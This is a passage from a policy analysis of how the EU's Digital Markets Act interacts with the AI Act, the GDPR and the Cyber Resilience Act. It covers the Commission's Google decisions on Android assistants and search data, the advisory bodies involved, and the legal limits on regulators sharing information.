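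She also points out that the decision does not cover the iPhone. Apple and Google announced a partnership on Gemini in January 2026, and she wants the Commission to investigate it if Apple does not open iOS to rival assistants. If Gemini also powered the iPhone's own assistant, opening Android alone would leave Google's model privileged on both main phone systems.

When the Commission consulted on the DMA and AI for its 2026 review, many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules. A large number wanted new ones, such as a separate category for generative AI. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their allies, advised caution, arguing that the market is young and competitive. The Commission chose to enforce the existing rules first. In a staff paper of April 2026, it promised to monitor whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants and whether a market investigation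 into new rules is needed. By then, no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

The evidence so far supports the Commission's choice for the first danger, since on paper it opened Android to rival assistants within six months and without new legislation. There is less evidence on the second danger, because no AI assistant is yet a designated gatekeeper service.

Designation would also change how the DMA and the AI Act interact. They rarely conflict now because the DMA mostly binds Google and the AI Act mostly binds its rivals. If the Commission designated an assistant such as ChatGPT, its maker would have to open it to other companies under Article 6(7) of the DMA while limiting its systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act. The maker might then refuse a company access to a function because it could be dangerously misused. The DMA's integrity exception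 covers damage to the assistant, but it was not written for harm that someone might use the assistant to do to others. The DMA's general duty to comply with other laws would help, but the Commission would have to decide how much of the maker's caution the AI Act requires and how much only protects the maker from competition.

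## The committees and boards: who advises, who binds

When the Commission judges an AI company's caution, several groups of national and European authorities can advise it on how the DMA fits with other laws. Of the five bodies in the table, only the EDPB can settle a dispute with a binding decision, and its decisions bind data protection authorities, not the Commission.

| Body | Members | What it may do | Legal force |
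|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Group (Article 40 DMA) | BEREC, the EDPB, the EDPS, and the EU networks of competition, consumer and media authorities; the Commission chairs | Advise on how the DMA fits with other laws and on possible new rules | Advice only |
| Digital Markets Advisory Committee (Article 50 DMA) | Delegates of the member states; the Commission chairs without a vote | Give opinions on draft DMA decisions | The Commission must take "utmost account" of an opinion but may depart from it |
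| EDPB | Heads of the national data protection authorities and the EDPS; the Commission attends without a vote | Issue guidelines and opinions, and settle disputes between data protection authorities | Binding on those authorities when it settles a dispute |
| AI Board (Article 65 AI Act) | One representative per member state; the EDPS observes, and the AI Office attends without a vote | Advise the Commission and member states, and help coordinate national authorities | Advice only |
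| CRA cooperation group (Article 52 CRA) | National market surveillance authorities | Coordinate enforcement and joint checks | No power to bind members or companies |

### The High-Level Group

The Commission set up the High-Level Group in March 2023 to keep the DMA consistent with other laws that apply to gatekeepers. According to the Commission's staff paper of April 2026, the full group had met five times by the end of 2025, and its sub-groups on data, messaging and AI had met 13 times between them. Its most useful result so far is the joint guidelines that its discussions led the Commission and the EDPB to write.

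The group is much less useful in an actual dispute, because neither it nor its sub-groups may be involved in ongoing DMA proceedings. The rule is understandable, since some members come from authorities that may be investigating the same company. But it meant that the data sub-group, which had discussed the sharing of search data in general terms, could not help work out how Google should anonymise the data once the Commission opened the Google case in January 2026.

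The group's members agreed in 2024 that the DMA applies to AI systems built into services the Commission has designated. Their second text, the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), acknowledges the tension between the DMA and the GDPR over sharing data and calls coordination "the cornerstone of an effective enforcement". That is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't help an official choose between two levels of anonymisation. The members also want the laws to use consistent terms for AI, and say the DMA's coverage of AI services still needs clarifying.

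In the paper, the members also read the Meta judgment as requiring sincere cooperation from authorities "at both national and EU-level", which supports the view that the Commission has to consult too. They propose cooperation mechanisms that include enforcement, but the group could not run one for open DMA cases unless the Commission lifted the ban on its involvement.

No cybersecurity or AI Act authority is a member of the DMA High-Level Group. According to the European Commission's *DMA High-Level Group* page, the members regularly invite regulators responsible for the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, but the page does not mention cybersecurity. The group may still gain some expertise by chance, because a few national regulators have several jobs. Finland's Traficom, for example, regulates telecoms and houses the national cyber security centre.

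This gap affects what the group discusses. Its AI paper covers laws on media and political advertising but never mentions the CRA. The conference on cooperation between regulators that the EDPB (2026) held in March also had no panel on cybersecurity; its three panels dealt with competition law, the DMA and the Digital Services Act. Four months later the Commission ordered Google to open Android's most sensitive functions, a decision on which cybersecurity authorities would have had a great deal to say. Article 40 of the DMA lists the group's members, so giving ENISA or the CRA authorities a permanent seat would require an amendment, but inviting them would not.

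### The AI Board and the CRA group

The AI Board and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) High-Level Group, neither of which can make binding decisions, both met on 20 March 2026. The European Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2026) reports that the group discussed DMA investigations into AI and cloud services. The Board discussed the AI Act and the EU's plan to promote AI, according to the Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

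The Board does its practical work in sub-groups, including one for market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems, and one for the authorities that approve independent testing bodies. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, a letter to member states, asked countries that had not yet designated their authorities to nominate provisional representatives. A sub-group with provisional members is a weak basis for a common position on AI assistants. The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the Office then decides whether to act.

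The CRA's group has had little to decide so far because the law's main requirements do not apply yet. But if the group does not give its view before Google settles the certification terms for AI assistants in May 2027, Google will write the security criteria without a common position from the authorities that will later check Android.

### How a specification decision passes through the system

The Commission needs no other authority's agreement to open a specification proceeding. Once it publishes its draft measures, any authority can comment, just as any company can. In Google's search data case, the Commission also wrote to the EDPB, whose chair, Talus, could only "encourage" it to adopt the board's suggestions. The Commission then submits a draft decision to the Advisory Committee, adopts the decision, and defends it before the General Court if the gatekeeper sues.

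Under the DMA, the committee gives its opinion through the advisory procedure in Article 4 of Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on such committees. If it votes, an opinion needs a simple majority of all members, which is 14 of the 27 member states. The Commission then decides. It could lawfully adopt a specification decision that all 27 countries opposed, although it would have to show that it had taken their objections seriously. Some other EU acts go through a stricter procedure, in which a qualified majority against the draft normally blocks it, which takes at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

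The delegates come from competition authorities and economics ministries, according to the European Commission's staff paper. The national data protection and cybersecurity authorities have no seat. A delegate can raise a privacy or security problem, but probably only if someone in their own country has pointed it out.

Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions handle personal data, may require the Commission to consult the EDPS on a specification decision under the DMA. It requires consultation when the Commission prepares an implementing act that affects people's data protection rights, and its wording covers specification decisions because they are formally implementing acts. The Commission could answer that the rule is meant for general legislation, not for an order to one company. If the duty applies, the EDPS normally has up to eight weeks to reply, which fits within the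 six-month deadline. The Commission would not have to follow the advice, but a company could ask the General Court to annul a decision adopted without it.

The European Parliament and the Council can also object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then review it and say whether it will keep the draft. Nobody outside the Commission can block a specification decision before adoption, and a late reply from another authority does not extend the deadline. A data protection or security authority can delay a decision only by persuading the Commission to rethink its measures.

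### Little sign of open disagreement

The public record contains little evidence of dispute. The staff paper reports that the Advisory Committee assisted with every relevant decision, and mentions no negative opinion. The only criticism it records from the committee is a suggestion, made at the meeting of 5 June 2025, that the Commission could use the committee more for debating policy and priorities. The paper mentions no dispute in the High-Level Group either.

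These are the Commission's own summaries, so they are weak evidence that everybody agreed. The committee's voting results belong in a public register, and the DMA requires the Commission to publish the committee's opinion with its decision. But the delegates' discussions are confidential, so the public could learn that a vote was 20 to 7 without learning why seven countries voted against.

The High-Level Group also publishes minutes. Those in the European Commission's *2nd Meeting of the High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act* (2023) are still marked "draft – confidential". *DMA High Level Group* (2025), a correspondence on the AsktheEU website, shows that officials blacked out parts of the Commission's briefings for the group's fourth meeting before releasing them on request. The EDPB's letter on search data is more informative than these documents because it lists specific changes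 that readers can compare with the final decision.

### What authorities can do after adoption

The company concerned has two months and ten days to challenge a decision, which is why Google went to court in late September. Any member state may also sue, without showing that the decision affects it. A national data protection or cybersecurity authority would find it very hard to sue in its own name, because it would have to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually.

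Data protection authorities have stronger powers over the gatekeeper itself. The Irish authority could investigate Google's dataset and propose an order. Its counterparts in other countries would have four weeks to object, and the EDPB would settle any serious dispute between them. In urgent cases, any national authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway's authority used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and that October the EDPB ordered the Irish authority to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. An authority worried about Google's search data could try the same after sharing begins in January 2027, but only for the data of people on its territory. The Commission could reply that the DMA forbids national decisions that conflict with its own, and a court would have to decide whether that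 rule applies to data protection.

A data protection authority cannot declare a Commission decision invalid. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, the CJEU held that only the CJEU can do so. It also held that an authority must still examine people's complaints, and must be able to take its doubts to a national court, which can refer the question to the CJEU. That reasoning should also apply to a DMA decision that affects personal data.

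National courts can also hear disputes between companies about the DMA. The European Commission's staff paper reports close to ten such proceedings. In August 2025, at the request of a rival email provider, the Regional Court of Mainz ordered Alphabet to stop requiring a Gmail account when users set up Android phones. The developer of a rival AI assistant could sue in the same way if Google refused to certify the assistant. If the court doubted that the Commission's measures were valid, it could refer the question to the CJEU.

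From December 2027, the CRA will give cybersecurity authorities a different route. Suppose the Dutch authority finds that scammers are abusing the switch that lets Android users bypass certification, and Google refuses to change it. The authority can provisionally restrict the product on the Dutch market, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states. If another member state objects within three months, or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission has nine months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified.

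The Dutch authority could therefore delay part of the Android decision in one country, but the institution that adopted the decision would rule on the delay. Google or the Netherlands could challenge that ruling in court. The CRA gives security authorities an early say over their own markets, but they have no independent European board to settle the dispute, as data protection authorities do.

### Files that authorities may not share

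On 17 July 2026, the day after the Commission adopted both Google decisions, the EDPB (2026) asked it to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information. *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* (Figueiredo, 2026), an MLex report, adds that the board considers the matter more urgent because complaints, including those driven by AI, are becoming more complex.

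According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission had already found in its 2024 report on the GDPR that several coordination bodies, including the High-Level Group, were not enough.

Two kinds of rules limit what authorities can share with each other. The first is professional secrecy, which Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes on EU staff and Article 54 of the GDPR imposes on the staff of data protection authorities. The second, found in many laws, limits what an authority may do with information it has collected. Article 36 of the DMA, for example, allows the Commission to use most of the information it collects under the DMA only for the purposes of that law. Lawmakers have written exceptions one at a time, so the exceptions are patchy.

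| Who holds the information | Who wants it | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's DMA team | National competition authorities | Facts and legal points, including confidential information |
| The Commission's DMA team | EDPB | Gatekeepers' audited reports on how they profile consumers, which authorities may use to enforce the GDPR |
| The Commission's DMA team | CRA authorities | Published material; the DMA has no specific exception |
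| CRA authorities | Data protection authorities | Relevant findings, and product documentation on request |
| AI Office, on AI systems it supervises | The Commission's DMA team | Published decisions; the rest only for the purposes of the AI Act |

Competition authorities have the broadest exception. The Bundeskartellamt can receive a confidential DMA document that the Irish data protection authority cannot, even if the document is about personal data.

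Suppose the Irish authority wanted to check whether Google's search data are anonymous enough. The Commission has the tests Google and the outside experts carried out, but it could not hand over the confidential parts. The Irish authority would have to use its own powers to demand documents from Google, without knowing exactly which documents exist, and it might repeat months of work. The EDPB had the same difficulty in May 2026, when it based its comments on the measures the Commission had published for consultation.

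Authorities can still exchange legal views and timetables. According to the European Commission's annual report for 2025, the Commission and the Irish authority regularly informed each other about their separate investigations of Meta's "pay or consent" model. Authorities can also share a company's documents if it agrees, but a company under investigation has little reason to agree if the documents would help a second authority to fine it.

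Companies have a legitimate interest in these limits because they must answer the Commission's questions or face fines, and they disclose trade secrets for a stated purpose. The CJEU drew a sensible line in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities could not use information the Commission had collected under EU competition law as evidence in cases under national law. But the authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could open their own investigation because of what they had learned. A new law could adopt this line, with tighter rules for trade secrets. EU competition authorities already exchange confidential evidence under a 2003 regulation that restricts its later use.

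The EDPB repeated its request in a letter to the Commission on 12 November 2026. On 2 December it published the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, after consulting regulators in other fields for twelve weeks. Such agreements can help two authorities organise their contacts, but they cannot override a secrecy duty in legislation. The legal basis still needs a Commission proposal and the consent of the Parliament and the Council, and PPC Land notes that these steps have no fixed timetable.

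### One regulator, a clearing house or the existing powers

The most radical solution would be a single EU digital regulator for all four laws. Each case would have one file and one deadline, and Google would receive one answer about how strongly to anonymise its data. Small companies would gain even more, because they cannot easily follow the views of a dozen authorities.

A merged regulator would face serious legal obstacles. The Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. The Commission cannot take on that role because it is a political body, so the regulator would have to be a new agency. But under case law going back to the CJEU's *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU may not give agencies wide discretion over policy, and deciding how far to open a market involves a lot of discretion. Even if lawyers solved this, a merged regulator would have to weigh privacy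 against competition internally. The EDPB's letter persuaded the Commission to tighten its search data measures, and everyone can see what the EDPB asked for. In a single regulator, the privacy team might make the same points in an internal memo and lose the argument without anyone outside knowing.

Separate authorities have drawbacks too, and independent authorities can disagree even within one field. According to PPC Land, data protection authorities in three member states took three different views of the legal ground for using personal data in a clinical trial. A privacy authority that takes a year to answer a simple question also harms companies waiting to enter a market.

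A standing clearing house would give authorities a place to discuss individual cases without changing their powers. The EDPS proposed a voluntary network of this kind, the Digital Clearinghouse, in 2016, and published plans for a second version in January 2025. To be useful in a case like Google's, a clearing house would need to be able to discuss open proceedings, exchange confidential documents lawfully and set deadlines for replies. Security and AI Act authorities would have to be full members.

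Creating another body would be a mistake, given that the Commission itself found several of the existing ones insufficient in 2024. Giving these functions to the High-Level Group would be better. During the DMA review, several ministries and national authorities said that the group should play a central and possibly more prominent role. The Commission replied in its staff paper that the group had fulfilled its purpose, though it promised to keep looking for ways to improve cooperation. That answer is too complacent, because the group cannot discuss open DMA cases.

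On data protection, the Commission could get a firmer answer under existing law. Article 64 of the GDPR lets it ask the EDPB for a formal opinion on a matter that affects several member states. The EDPB has eight weeks to respond and can extend that by six. If a national authority does not follow the opinion, the Commission or another authority concerned can bring the matter back to the EDPB, which can then issue a binding decision. An opinion on Google's dataset would have done much more than a letter of comments to reduce the chance of a later contradictory order from the Irish authority.

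The timing would have been tight. Eight weeks from the Commission's letter of 16 April 2026 would have ended on 11 June, and fourteen weeks on 23 July, four days before the Commission's deadline. In future cases the Commission could ask earlier, for instance by sending the EDPB its main options before publishing draft measures.

The CRA has no equivalent, but its authorities could agree on a common response when Google consults on its Android certification terms in February 2027. Google would not have to accept the response, but the Commission would know the authorities' views before anyone applied to certify an assistant.
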